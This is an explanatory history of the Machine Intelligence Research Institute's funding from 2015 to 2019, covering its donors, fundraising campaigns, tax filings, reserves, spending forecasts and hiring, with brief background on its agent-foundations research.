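# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was funded, 2015–2019

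## What MIRI was and who paid for it before 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of the 2010s its staff worked on the mathematics of safe artificial intelligence. They studied how to design a machine more capable than any human so that it reliably does what people want. Gifts and grants paid for nearly all of this work. MIRI's yearly spending rose from about $1.7 million in 2015 to about $6 million in 2019, while outside reviewers doubted the research would help.

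Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on Form 990, the yearly public return that US tax-exempt organisations file, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. In practice, the institute spent its first decade mostly on persuasion. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later became one of MIRI's largest funders, described its work in those years as public writing, efforts to influence intellectuals, and a conference called the Singularity Summit, which ran from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, at first on the blog Overcoming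 Bias and from 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site he started with those essays as its initial content.

The institute then gave up most of these activities. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, and it moved its teaching of reasoning skills into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Because of the sale, it had to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer. On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced the new name and "a singular focus on research". MIRI no longer had income from Summit tickets, and some donors who had cared mainly about the reasoning work moved their gifts to the new charity, as both organisations had planned. From 2013 on, MIRI had to find donors who wanted to fund mathematical research.

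### Agent foundations

This mathematics was called agent foundations, the study of how an idealised agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, ought to reason and decide. It was meant to fill a gap that Soares described in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a public question session held in June 2015, just after he became MIRI's director. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as producing as much diamond as possible. MIRI's research agenda sorted the open problems into three groups, which Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, listed as high reliability (agents that reason soundly), error tolerance (agents that people can correct after a mistake) and value specification (agents with the right objectives). One of the reliability problems was logical uncertainty. A machine must often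 assign a probability to a claim that it could settle only by a long calculation, such as the value of a distant digit of π. Its probabilities should be logically consistent, so that those of "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" never add up to more than 1. They should also fit the evidence, so that after seeing enough digits the machine expects 3 and 8 to turn up equally often, even without a proof that they do. In 2015 MIRI's researchers had one algorithm that met the logical requirement and another that met the empirical one, and the two appeared to be incompatible.

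Many machine-learning researchers doubted that such results would ever be useful. The field was advancing by trial and error with neural networks, and a theory of ideal reasoners might be irrelevant to whatever system finally worked. Soares acknowledged that some researchers thought AI safety was urgent but did not think better theory was what it lacked. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called the approach "one of the most controversial and ambitious" in the field. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, recalled that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had "strong reservations" about the research even as it gave MIRI a grant.

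### The donors MIRI brought into 2015

MIRI's most prominent early backer was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and first outside investor in Facebook. He first supported the institute by matching other donors' gifts up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. Donors gave enough to claim the full amount, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors during the campaign. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), he gave $250,000 in the twelve months from March 2013. He gave about the same amount in calendar 2014, including $100,000 in matching money. The two periods overlap by two months, so both figures may include the same gift. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total at $1,627,000.

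Other wealthy supporters also matched donations. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and Edwin Evans, a company founder, together matched $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. In the summer of 2014 they and Richard Schwall, who runs a small charity concerned with human extinction, offered $200,000 in matching funds, and 116 donors gave enough to claim it.

Jed McCaleb's gift did more than any of these to change what MIRI could do. McCaleb, who had created the payment network Ripple and founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, gave in XRP, Ripple's currency. Bourgon recorded $526,316 from him in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. At the exchange rate of the day, the first gift was the largest single donation in MIRI's history, and MIRI (2014) expected it, together with a successful fundraiser, to pay for the start of a full-time research team. Two full-time researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares,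 joined that April. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, later wrote that the donation had moved the research programme forward faster than he had planned.

The gift's exact value was uncertain. XRP's price rose soon after McCaleb donated it, and by late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its holding for roughly $227,000, more than 40% of the value it had assigned to the entire gift. MIRI held more XRP than it thought prudent and offered to sell some to its supporters.

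In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser listed the five largest sources of that year's contributions, meaning gifts and grants without investment income or book sales:

| Source, 2014 | Approximate amount | Sponsors' and prize money included |
|---|---|---|
| Summer matching challenge | $400,000 | $200,000 from Tallinn, Evans and Schwall |
| Winter matching challenge | $200,000 | $100,000 from the Thiel Foundation |
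| SV Gives, a one-day campaign | $175,000 | $63,000 in prizes and matching |
| Thiel Foundation, given outright | $150,000 | none |
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $105,000 | none |

These five lines make up about $1.03 million of the $1,237,557 total. Thiel's foundation, McCaleb and the three summer sponsors together supplied roughly 45% of the year's contributions.

MIRI reached a very different kind of donor through SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraiser that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ran on 6 May 2014 as the region's first day of giving. The minimum donation was $10, and the event raised $7.9 million for local charities, according to Palo Alto Online's *SV Gives fundraiser nets nearly 8 million* (2014). Every hour the organisers awarded $2,000 to the charity with the most individual donors, and one person could give in as many hours as they liked. MIRI's staff saw that these rules favoured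 a small, well-coordinated following. In *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving*, posted on LessWrong, they asked readers to give $10 in every hour they were awake, and asked those overseas to cover the hours when North America slept. MIRI won 21 of the 24 hourly prizes, according to *MIRI donation collaboration station redux the final push*, which brought it $42,000 from sources that would not normally have given to it. The same post put MIRI's total for the day at about $110,000, well below the $175,000 that Muehlhauser published the following year.

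The campaign brought in many first-time donors, most of whom gave small amounts, and the number of new donors fell again in 2015. The campaign is better evidence that MIRI's supporters followed it closely than that it had wider appeal. A survey supports this reading. Early in 2014 Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in the previous year how they had found MIRI. Of the about 35 who replied, at least 25 had found it through Yudkowsky's writing, 21 of them through his posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction he was publishing in instalments. Nearly all the respondents said they gave because they thought the mission highly important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research.

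Muehlhauser wrote that it had "remained very difficult" to win donors who had not already spent a long time with these ideas, so MIRI would direct newcomers to LessWrong and related communities before asking them for money. MIRI had also begun applying for grants in late 2013, but by April 2014 none of those applications had produced any money.

Bourgon noted Thiel's "discontinuation of support in 2015" but gave no reason for it. In a talk at the Oxford Union, partly transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel recalled that by 2015 the people around the institute no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward, and that the mood had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite", from wanting technology to remake humanity to wanting to slow it down. This may be why he left, but he did not say so. The talk is also weak evidence of what he thought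 at the time, because he was looking back over some eight years with a despairing 2022 post by Yudkowsky in hand. Thiel had supplied a fifth of MIRI's contributions the year before, but new funders more than replaced his money, and contributions rose in 2015.

### The change in public interest

Those funders arrived when long-term AI risk had suddenly become a respectable subject. In mid-2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might surpass human intelligence and why people might then fail to control them. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk repeated the warning to the press. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, brought the small groups working on the problem to Puerto Rico to meet leading academics and people from companies such as Google DeepMind. An open letter called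 for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave $10 million for grants, a little of which reached MIRI. In *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*, Soares (2015) wrote that a year earlier such questions had been "nearly invisible in mainstream discussions" of AI.

MIRI had done little of the public work itself. Muehlhauser wrote that its outreach had declined during 2014 and that the surge of attention was "due mostly to the efforts of others". Some of those people had ties to MIRI. Bostrom was a MIRI research advisor, and MIRI helped to promote his book in the United States. Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had been giving to MIRI for years. MIRI (2015) also told its donors that a significant part of the research priorities document accompanying the open letter drew on its own work. A donor who took the book, the conference and the letter as three separate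 endorsements would have been counting some of the same people more than once. These people agreed that the problem was important, but one could sign the letter while thinking that agent foundations was the wrong way to solve it.

On 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that he was stepping down as MIRI's executive director to take a research post at GiveWell. Three years earlier, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had published a long critique of the institute and declined to recommend it. Soares, who had been on MIRI's staff for a little over a year, took over on 1 June. He had been working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. He promised more engagement with academic researchers, and said his expectations for the next five years ranged from "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars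 flowing into the field.

### The donor's problem

Soares held his question session on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Some of its members practise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. One of the donors who announced gifts under the LessWrong copy of MIRI's 2015 appeal had just given $5,000 on top of $1,000 a month. Asked where the money came from, the donor described a "somewhat upper middle class job", cheap living, inexpensive hobbies and a decision to put donations first.

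MIRI was an obvious candidate for people with this outlook, since Soares knew of no other group working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. One questioner at the session said that new effective altruists reasoned their way from doing the most good to preventing human extinction, and from there to AI as the largest danger, but then often gave to MIRI with "very little thought". Soares replied that this had not been his experience. Potential donors called MIRI to ask who in the field most needed money, and in 2014 MIRI had sent several of them to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which was shorter of funds. By his account, some donors did consider where their money would go furthest, though they sought advice from MIRI, itself a possible recipient.

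Another questioner asked him about an essay by Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who was sceptical of causes without a record of results. Soares answered that people have a good record of producing mathematics when they try, and that the neglect of AI safety seemed to him worse than that of global poverty. But he conceded that the comparison rested on "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and that the movement would need better methods for judging this kind of research. One donor to the 2015 appeal gave $540, partly out of enthusiasm for a proposed project in type theory, but explained that he would make a gift in the thousands to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households, rather than to a "hobby-horse organization".

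Most supporters had no such way to judge the research. Few of them could have had the training to check a theorem about logical uncertainty, and even a correct theorem might not matter to machines that nobody had yet built. The specialists best placed to advise them disagreed. MIRI's income still grew for most of the next few years, which raises the question of what its funders based their decisions on.

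## Income, spending and reserves, 2014–2019

MIRI's tax returns (Form 990) show when its funders' money arrived and how long MIRI took to spend it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in the news organisation ProPublica's database of American nonprofits, lists the main figures from each year's return. In the table, the surplus or deficit also includes what MIRI earned from investments and book sales. Net assets are what MIRI owned on 31 December minus what it owed, or roughly its savings. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

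| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.24 | 0.95 | +0.18 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | +0.01 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | +0.59 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | +3.81 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | +2.05 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | −1.29 | 8.62 |

Contributions rose steadily until 2016, then jumped far beyond what MIRI had planned for. In January 2016, MIRI had set a goal of taking in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to support about ten full-time researchers (MIRI, 2017). Donors gave more than that in 2016 and nearly three times as much in 2017. Spending followed one to two years later. It rose by 20% in 2017, 72% in 2018 and 65% in 2019, when it exceeded income by $1.29 million.

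Part of the delay was due to when the money arrived. Much of the new money in 2017 was cryptocurrency, and a large share of it came in December, when prices were near their peak and the year's budget was almost spent. According to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a line-by-line copy of the 2018 return, MIRI began 2018 with about $3.75 million in cash, almost half of its total assets. The rest of the delay came from hiring, which took most of the next two years.

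Higher spending on fundraising does not explain the growth. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), a copy of its filing for 2016, lists fundraising costs of $69,133 that year, or about three cents for each dollar received. In 2018 the cost was $23,500, less than half a cent per dollar. Such figures depend on estimates of how staff divide their time, but they would still be very small even if those estimates were far off.

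The surpluses and deficits in the table do not fully account for the changes in MIRI's net assets. In 2018 MIRI took in $2.05 million more than it spent, but its net assets rose by only $1.26 million. The difference of $788,889 was an unrealised loss, a fall in the value of investments MIRI still held. The tax form excludes such losses and gains from revenue until the owner sells. In 2019 net assets fell by only $0.29 million despite a much larger deficit, so about $1 million must have come from outside reported revenue, most likely from rising investments. MIRI's savings grew by $6.4 million from the end of 2014 to the end of 2019, and about a fifth of that growth did not come from reported income exceeding spending.

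### Why MIRI's own totals differ from the filings

MIRI published its own donation totals in its annual reviews. It reported $1,584,109 for 2015 and $2,285,200 for 2016, and MIRI (2018) reported $5,849,500 for 2017. All three totals are within $8,000 of the figures on its tax returns. For 2018, MIRI (2019) gave a total of "just over $5.1M", but the tax return lists $5,518,515, roughly $0.4 million, or about 7%, more.

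MIRI attributed the differences generally to tracking donations internally in a slightly different way from the one its financial statements required. In its review of 2016, it had also said that its totals left out gifts in kind (goods or services rather than money) and that it often made small corrections to its donation records. On its 2018 campaign page, MIRI (2018) counted about $4.3 million raised by 25 November, excluding money earmarked for AI Impacts, an independent research group housed at MIRI. If the annual review also excluded that money, this would account for some of the gap, but MIRI did not say whether it did. Nor did it put an amount on any of these differences. It expected them to be slight, which was true for 2015 to 2017 but not for 2018.

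MIRI's income fell by 12% from 2017 to 2018 according to its own figures, but by less than 6% according to its tax returns. The two sources give almost the same income for 2017, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from their figures for 2018.

The filings are more reliable for comparing one year with another. In 2014 MIRI switched to accrual accounting, which records income when a donor commits to it and costs when MIRI incurs them, regardless of when the cash changes hands. The years in the table therefore share one method, but comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The accounts behind the later filings were also checked more closely. California law requires a charity that raises more than $2 million in a year to have an outside accountant audit its statements, and MIRI passed that amount in 2016. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists accountants' reviews, which are less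 thorough than audits, for 2012 to 2015 and full audits for every year since. However, only the reviews MIRI wrote itself break the money down by donor, because the public copy of a Form 990 withholds the names of large contributors and what each gave.

The spending figures also differ, but by less and for a clearer reason. MIRI said it spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $90,000 more than the $3.66 million on its return. It had renovated a new office that year, and accountants treat a renovation as an asset and spread its cost over several years, so most of the cost does not appear as an expense in the year of the work. On the 2018 return, the value of MIRI's buildings and equipment after depreciation rose by $137,303, more than enough to cover the difference.

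### How long the reserves would last

Runway is how long existing reserves would last at the expected rate of spending. It can be estimated simply by dividing net assets at the end of a year by the following year's expenses. For the end of 2015, this gives $2.26 million ÷ $1.76 million, or about 1.3 years. The result rises to 1.5 years at the end of 2016 and 2.1 years at the end of 2017, then falls to 1.5 years at the end of 2018. At the end of 2019 it is $8.62 million ÷ $7.72 million, or about 1.1 years, roughly half the 2017 figure even though MIRI's net assets had grown by a million dollars since then.

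The calculation uses MIRI's actual 2018 spending, which nobody there knew at the end of 2017. MIRI's forecast at the time was $2.8 million. At that rate its savings would have lasted 2.7 years, so MIRI had reason to think its finances were stronger than they proved to be.

Net assets also overstate what an organisation can spend at short notice. Of the $8.9 million at the end of 2018, about $7.5 million was in cash and publicly traded securities. Another $1.1 million was owed or pledged to MIRI, and donors had restricted the use of $424,000 of the total. The cash and securities would have covered about 1.2 years of spending at the 2019 rate. In November 2018, MIRI had estimated its reserves at about 1.5 years of spending, based on a budget of $4.8 million that proved too low.

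In its 2019 appeal to donors, MIRI (2019) said that reserves covering 1.25 to 1.5 years of spending were "exactly where we want to be", enough to keep hiring and to honour the salaries it had promised. Its net assets at the end of 2019 would cover just under 1.3 years at its planned 2020 budget of $6.8 million, near the bottom of that range. They covered less time at its actual 2020 spending of $7.72 million.

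A year earlier MIRI had described a different rule of thumb, to "make enough each year to pay for the next year". According to its filings, contributions in 2015 fell slightly short of 2016 expenses, those in 2016 slightly exceeded 2017 expenses, and those in 2017 exceeded 2018 expenses by $2.2 million. But contributions in 2018 were about $0.5 million less than MIRI spent in 2019, and the $4.55 million contributed in 2019 covered only 59% of what it spent in 2020. By this test, MIRI had outgrown its income before the end of 2019, even though its savings still looked healthy.

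### Forecasts and outcomes

MIRI published a spending forecast with most of its appeals and later compared it with the result. The outcomes below are its own figures.

| Year | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2–2.2M | $2.1–2.5M | just below $2.1M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | about $3.5M | just over $3.75M |
| 2019 | $3.5M | $4.4–5.5M | about $6M |

In 2017 MIRI spent only slightly less than it had forecast, mainly because the researchers on one of its programmes, a plan for making machine-learning systems safe, moved to other projects. After that it underestimated its spending each time. In 2018 it spent a third more than it had forecast a year earlier. It revised the forecast to $3.5 million with about five weeks of the year left, and still spent a quarter of a million dollars more than that.

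MIRI spent well over its $2.8 million forecast in 2018, and more hiring than expected cannot explain this. The forecast already assumed that MIRI would succeed in its plan to add about ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. By late November 2018 it had added two, so hiring was, if anything, behind plan.

By MIRI's account, its income rose before its spending did. In the 2018 appeal it wrote that donors had given "significantly more funds than we anticipated" and that it had found more useful ways to spend them than it expected. It called the unexpected income "bonus" support and presented the past year as evidence that it could quickly put such money to good use, though it warned that it could not promise to do so again. This was a sensible case to make to donors unsure whether to give to an organisation that had just passed its highest fundraising target, but MIRI was judging the value of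 its own spending and had only had the money for a year.

MIRI forecast its 2019 spending by estimating a range for each major category and combining them. It found that nearly all the uncertainty came from how many researchers it would hire. MIRI acknowledged that the model treated the categories as independent and did not allow for spending more if it raised more. It also left out the cost of moving to new offices, so as to estimate spending in a normal year. The forecast of $4.4–5.5 million therefore did not cover everything MIRI would spend, and it is not perfectly comparable with the $6 million that followed.

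Even so, the 2019 miss was different from the one in 2018. Contributions fell that year, but MIRI was still paying for staff, offices and programmes it had taken on with the earlier money, and it was hiring faster. It had raised its internal estimates in the first quarter, and the $6 million was in line with their upper end. Because salaries are a continuing commitment, one good year of donations can raise costs for several years when most of the budget goes to staff.

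### What the extra money bought

MIRI could hire more people partly because its research had changed. Since 2017 it had been pursuing new projects that involved writing software, alongside its older work on agent foundations. Agent foundations had required recruits whose taste in research closely matched MIRI's. For the new projects, MIRI could also hire strong programmers with no doctorate or research experience. There were many more of these candidates, but they could earn a great deal elsewhere.

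Recruitment was the largest use of the additional money in 2018. MIRI ran eight workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where programmers spent several days discussing the dangers of AI. It paid all their expenses. MIRI gained one full-time employee and four interns from that year's participants, and thought about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organisations, which MIRI counted as a benefit because it wanted more people in the field. It ran eight more workshops in 2019, and by then most of its hires and trial employees came from them.

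MIRI spent about $170,000 beyond its plans on nine summer research interns, who stayed for an average of two and a half months. It offered higher wages than it otherwise would have, especially to engineers. It also gave $54,000, from a restricted grant rather than the general windfall, to two people who wanted time to retrain for work on AI safety. One of them went on to a research job at another organisation.

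MIRI spent about $300,000 on its new office in Berkeley. It had found few suitable places, and the best became available in November 2018, two months before staff could move. MIRI paid to secure the space early and to divide up its open layout, which it thought would distract researchers. It said that on its original budget it would almost certainly have settled for a much worse office. Other extra costs included legal fees for employees' visas.

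MIRI also raised pay. Some employees had asked for low salaries to save the organisation money, but by 2018 MIRI saw little point in the hardship this caused them. Soares earned $70,000 in 2017, $93,333 in 2018 and $128,290 in 2019. New senior staff cost more. Edward Kmett, a prominent developer of the programming language Haskell whose recruitment MIRI announced in November 2018, received $428,513 in 2019, more than three times as much as Soares. MIRI's total wages rose from about $1.2 million in 2017 to $3.2 million in 2019. This increase, which excludes payroll taxes and benefits, accounts for just over half of the rise in yearly spending.

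By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff, and a ninth was due to start in February, nearly meeting its goal of ten. The ninth would bring the research team to 20. These figures imply that the team had about 11 members at the end of 2017. Spending nearly tripled over the same two years, so the cost per researcher rose by more than half. Some of that rise came from the deliberate increase in pay, and some from recruitment costs.

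The new staff's output is much harder to judge, because MIRI kept most of the new research private. At the start of 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations programme, predicted how much progress its public work would make in five areas, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). At the end of the year he scored three areas below his predictions and two level with them. MIRI cautioned that the scores did not measure overall progress, because more of the work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. A year later, Soares reported that the new projects had made steady progress but more slowly than expected, and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. All of these assessments come from people with an interest in the work, so their reports of disappointment are more informative than their optimism.

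### After 2019

Income recovered in 2020. MIRI received $7.6 million in contributions and spent $7.7 million, and investment income left it with a small surplus. In 2021 a very large gift of cryptocurrency helped raise its revenue to $25.6 million, against expenses of $6.8 million. It ended that year with net assets of $29.6 million.

This time spending did not rise with income. MIRI was reconsidering its strategy and scaling back its research ambitions, and in 2022 its expenses fell to $5.3 million. It also largely stopped asking for money. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Contributions dropped to $0.6 million in 2024, the lowest total since at least 2010. MIRI ran deficits of $3.4 million in 2022 and about $5 million in each of the next two years, and by the end of 2024 it had $15.2 million left. Donors had restricted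 the use of about two-fifths of that.

MIRI ran another deficit in 2025. Its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* lists revenue of $4.6 million, including gains on investments it had not yet sold, and expenses of $7.7 million. Net assets fell to $12.4 million. MIRI spent $3.8 million on outreach and $1.8 million on research, close to the reverse of the year before.

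## The public fundraising campaigns and their regular donors

MIRI's public campaigns raised about $960,000 in 2015, roughly three-fifths of that year's contributions. The 2019 campaign raised $601,000, about an eighth of that year's much larger income. Apart from December 2017, when supporters gave $2.5 million in a month, campaigns raised between about $600,000 and $960,000 a year, so most of the lasting growth in income came from other sources. The campaigns are still the best record of how MIRI's ordinary supporters behaved, because several hundred people a year used them to decide whether to give and how much.

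### Letting donors choose the pace

Several of MIRI's earlier campaigns had relied on wealthy sponsors to match donations, but Soares dropped matching for his first campaign as director, in the summer of 2015. Soares (2015) wrote that the large donors who would normally have put up matching money were giving to the campaign directly. He instead published five funding targets, each with a plan for what MIRI would do if it reached that target. In *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), MIRI invited its donors to "decide how quickly we can grow".

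| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would have bought |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | Current work, a twelve-month runway, and one to three researchers beyond the five already employed or about to start |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A team of ten core researchers within the year, and side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | Someone to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, more competitive job offers, and specialists from outside MIRI's existing circle |
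| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Better equipment, conferences, programming tournaments, and the start of a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | A second research team, working in parallel on a different approach |

MIRI wanted specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build software for studying how a machine might reason about itself. The first two plans were fairly definite, with a number of researchers attached, but the last plan, for which MIRI was asking for more than three and a half times its annual spending, was not. When a reader asked what the second team's approach would be, MIRI replied that it had a few promising candidates and had not settled on one.

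MIRI supported the appeal with thirteen posts explaining points such as why to give now and how it differed from academic groups. Bensinger had just introduced himself to supporters as MIRI's outreach coordinator in the *July 2015 Newsletter* (Bensinger 2015). He took their questions by email, and MIRI posted the answers on Mondays and Fridays.

One reader of Soares's announcement liked having several targets because it "helps bring clarity to thinking about the effect of my possible donations". This clarity was more useful to large donors than to small ones. A $500 donation was very unlikely to change which target the campaign reached, and so whether MIRI would have a team of eight or ten. A $30,000 donation had a better chance. Many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 than in MIRI's past campaigns, although MIRI's new prominence in 2015 could explain the increase as well as the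 targets could.

The campaign raised $631,957 from 263 donors, over $200,000 more than any previous campaign. The totals are comparable even though MIRI had dropped donation matching, because both the 2014 and 2015 totals include the sponsors' money.

Donors had paid for the second plan, a team of ten. MIRI hired Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant between August and December, which brought the research team to six. It then deliberately slowed its growth to settle in the new staff and write up existing results. In its review of 2016, MIRI counted seven research fellows and assistant fellows, the number described in the $250,000 plan. It estimated that it was still three or four months from reaching ten, and it expected to take at least another six months to fill the type theorist's post. Because MIRI had chosen to absorb its new staff first, donors had less control over the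 pace of growth than the fundraiser's design implied.

### Six campaigns

MIRI again set several targets for its winter 2015 campaign, at $150,000, $450,000, $1 million and, as before, $6 million. Reaching the lowest would let it continue at its current level, and it thought $450,000 might let it skip a campaign the following summer. MIRI (2016) gave a combined total of $960,000 for the two 2015 campaigns, which leaves about $328,000 for the winter. Although this was less than $450,000, MIRI held no campaign in the summer of 2016.

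The table lists all six campaigns. Where MIRI corrected a total in a later review, the table has the corrected figure.

| Campaign | Lowest target | Highest target | Total | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000 | $6 million | $631,957 | 263 | $2,400 |
| Winter 2015 | $150,000 | $6 million | about $328,000 | – | – |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $1.25 million | $595,947 | 251 | $2,400 |
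| December 2017 | $625,000 | $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | $7,000 |
| November–December 2018 | $500,000 | $1.2 million | about $947,000 | 348 | $2,700 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $1 million | $601,120 | at least 259 | at most $2,300 |

In addition to cash from individual supporters, MIRI counted employers' matching contributions in its summer 2015 total when donors reported them, and in 2016 it also counted pledges to give later in the year.

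The average gift was between about $2,300 and $2,700 in every campaign with a donor count except 2017, when it nearly tripled. The number of donors also rose that year, by 43%, but the total more than quadrupled mainly because gifts were much larger on average. The average overstates the typical gift, because a few people gave a great deal and most donors gave far less than $2,400.

MIRI also narrowed the choice of fundraising targets it gave donors, and by 2019 it set only one. In summer 2015 the highest target was 24 times the lowest, and the plans for the two described different organisations. By 2016 the highest was less than twice the lowest, and the plans differed mainly in how much risk MIRI would take in hiring.

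### The autumn of 2016

In 2016 MIRI replaced its summer and winter campaigns with a single one, from 16 September to 31 October, partly so that staff would spend less of the year raising money. It began the campaign with enough reserves for about 14 months and set three targets. At $750,000 it could carry out its plans with some caution. At $1 million it would make hires it was less certain about, at the risk of letting its reserves fall below a year's spending. At $1.25 million it could grow faster than it expected to and avoid that risk. It thought money beyond that would hardly affect its plans for 2017.

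MIRI set the targets by assuming that four-fifths of the coming year's donations would arrive through the campaign. In 2015 the share had been about two-thirds, with $960,000 given through campaigns and $467,000 outside them, even though MIRI ran two campaigns that year, one of them in December. December is the busiest month for charitable giving in the United States, and the new campaign ended in October. MIRI tried to allow for this by asking its December donors to pledge early, so the $750,000 target depended on those donors committing sooner than they usually did.

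With twelve days left, the campaign had raised only $257,000, according to Yudkowsky (2016). He gave the figure in *What MIRI does, and why*, an email exchange with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, who had asked to read about MIRI's work. Yudkowsky told him that autumn might have been a bad time to ask for donations, and that some donors might have heard about a new $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and wrongly concluded that MIRI needed less. No gift followed, and MIRI staff have said that the institute decided against taking Epstein's money. The emails are in the files whose release the US Department of Justice announced in *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress.

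Supporters then nearly doubled the total in the final week, but the campaign still closed about $160,000 short of its lowest target. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI considered whether many donors were waiting until November or December to give, or whether support was in serious decline. It favoured the first explanation, but its donor records supported this only weakly. Eleven days after the campaign closed, MIRI's income for the year, including the Open Philanthropy grant, was $1.73 million, not enough to cover the year's costs.

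The two explanations called for different policies. If donors were waiting, MIRI could treat its income as steady and turn new donations into new researchers fairly quickly. If they were leaving, it would need a larger reserve before it hired anyone. The immediate decision was about the three-month trials MIRI used to test candidates before offering them permanent posts, because it had more candidates than it could afford to try. Each extra $75,000 a year in expected income would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five.

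Donations in December showed that the first explanation was correct. MIRI had made up the shortfall by 22 December, and it received about $430,000 that month, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it had been running winter campaigns. MIRI later reviewed when each donor had given and concluded that existing supporters had waited until the end of the year, rather than new ones arriving at the last moment. Some of them may have been responding to recommendations that several people in the field published that month.

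Merging the campaigns seems to have affected the timing of donations much more than the total. The autumn campaign and December together brought in about $1.03 million, compared with $960,000 from the two campaigns of 2015. Even some of that small increase may be double counting, because a pledge made in October and paid in December could appear in both the autumn and December figures. MIRI had a record December without a campaign, but it had not stopped asking for donations. Its November update included a progress bar for the missing $160,000 and warned supporters that it would have to hire much more slowly if they did not close the gap.

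Yudkowsky's worry about the grant is harder to dismiss, since nobody can observe the gifts that people decided not to make. But excluding Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI's contributions rose 13% in 2016, to about $1.79 million, and MIRI reported that small, mid-sized, large and very large donors all gave more than the year before. If the grant put people off, there were too few of them to stop contributions from growing.

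MIRI had also concluded that if donors closed the gap, it should not expect big swings in support from year to year. This proved wrong, as its next three campaigns raised $2.5 million, $0.9 million and $0.6 million.

### From windfall to shortfall

In 2017, MIRI moved the campaign to December. It was in a much stronger position by then and wanted 18 months of reserves, up from its earlier target of 12. According to MIRI (2018), $625,000 would pay for its hiring plans in 2018 but probably not in 2019, $850,000 would let it roughly double its research staff over the two years, and $1.25 million would protect its reserves if it hired faster than that and allow higher salaries for the strongest candidates. MIRI made no allowance for large, unexpected gifts in these figures. It told long-standing supporters that this might be a better year than most to consider funding other projects, though it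 said it knew of none where an extra dollar would do more good.

Donors gave twice the highest target. Two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, mostly from people whose holdings had risen sharply in value that year. Three professional poker players gave $300,000 as part of a scheme to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organisations. MIRI's fundraising had not included matching since Soares dropped it two years earlier, and this time outsiders designed the scheme.

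Apart from the largest gifts, the campaign looked ordinary. The poker players and the four other large donors that MIRI named gave about $1.59 million. The remaining $914,000 came from some 350 donors, who gave roughly $2,600 each on average, close to the average in every other year. The total from these donors was still considerably higher than in 2016, because there were about a hundred more of them. Although MIRI raised twice its highest target, it went on to hire at about the pace of its $850,000 plan, not the faster pace it had associated with raising $1.25 million.

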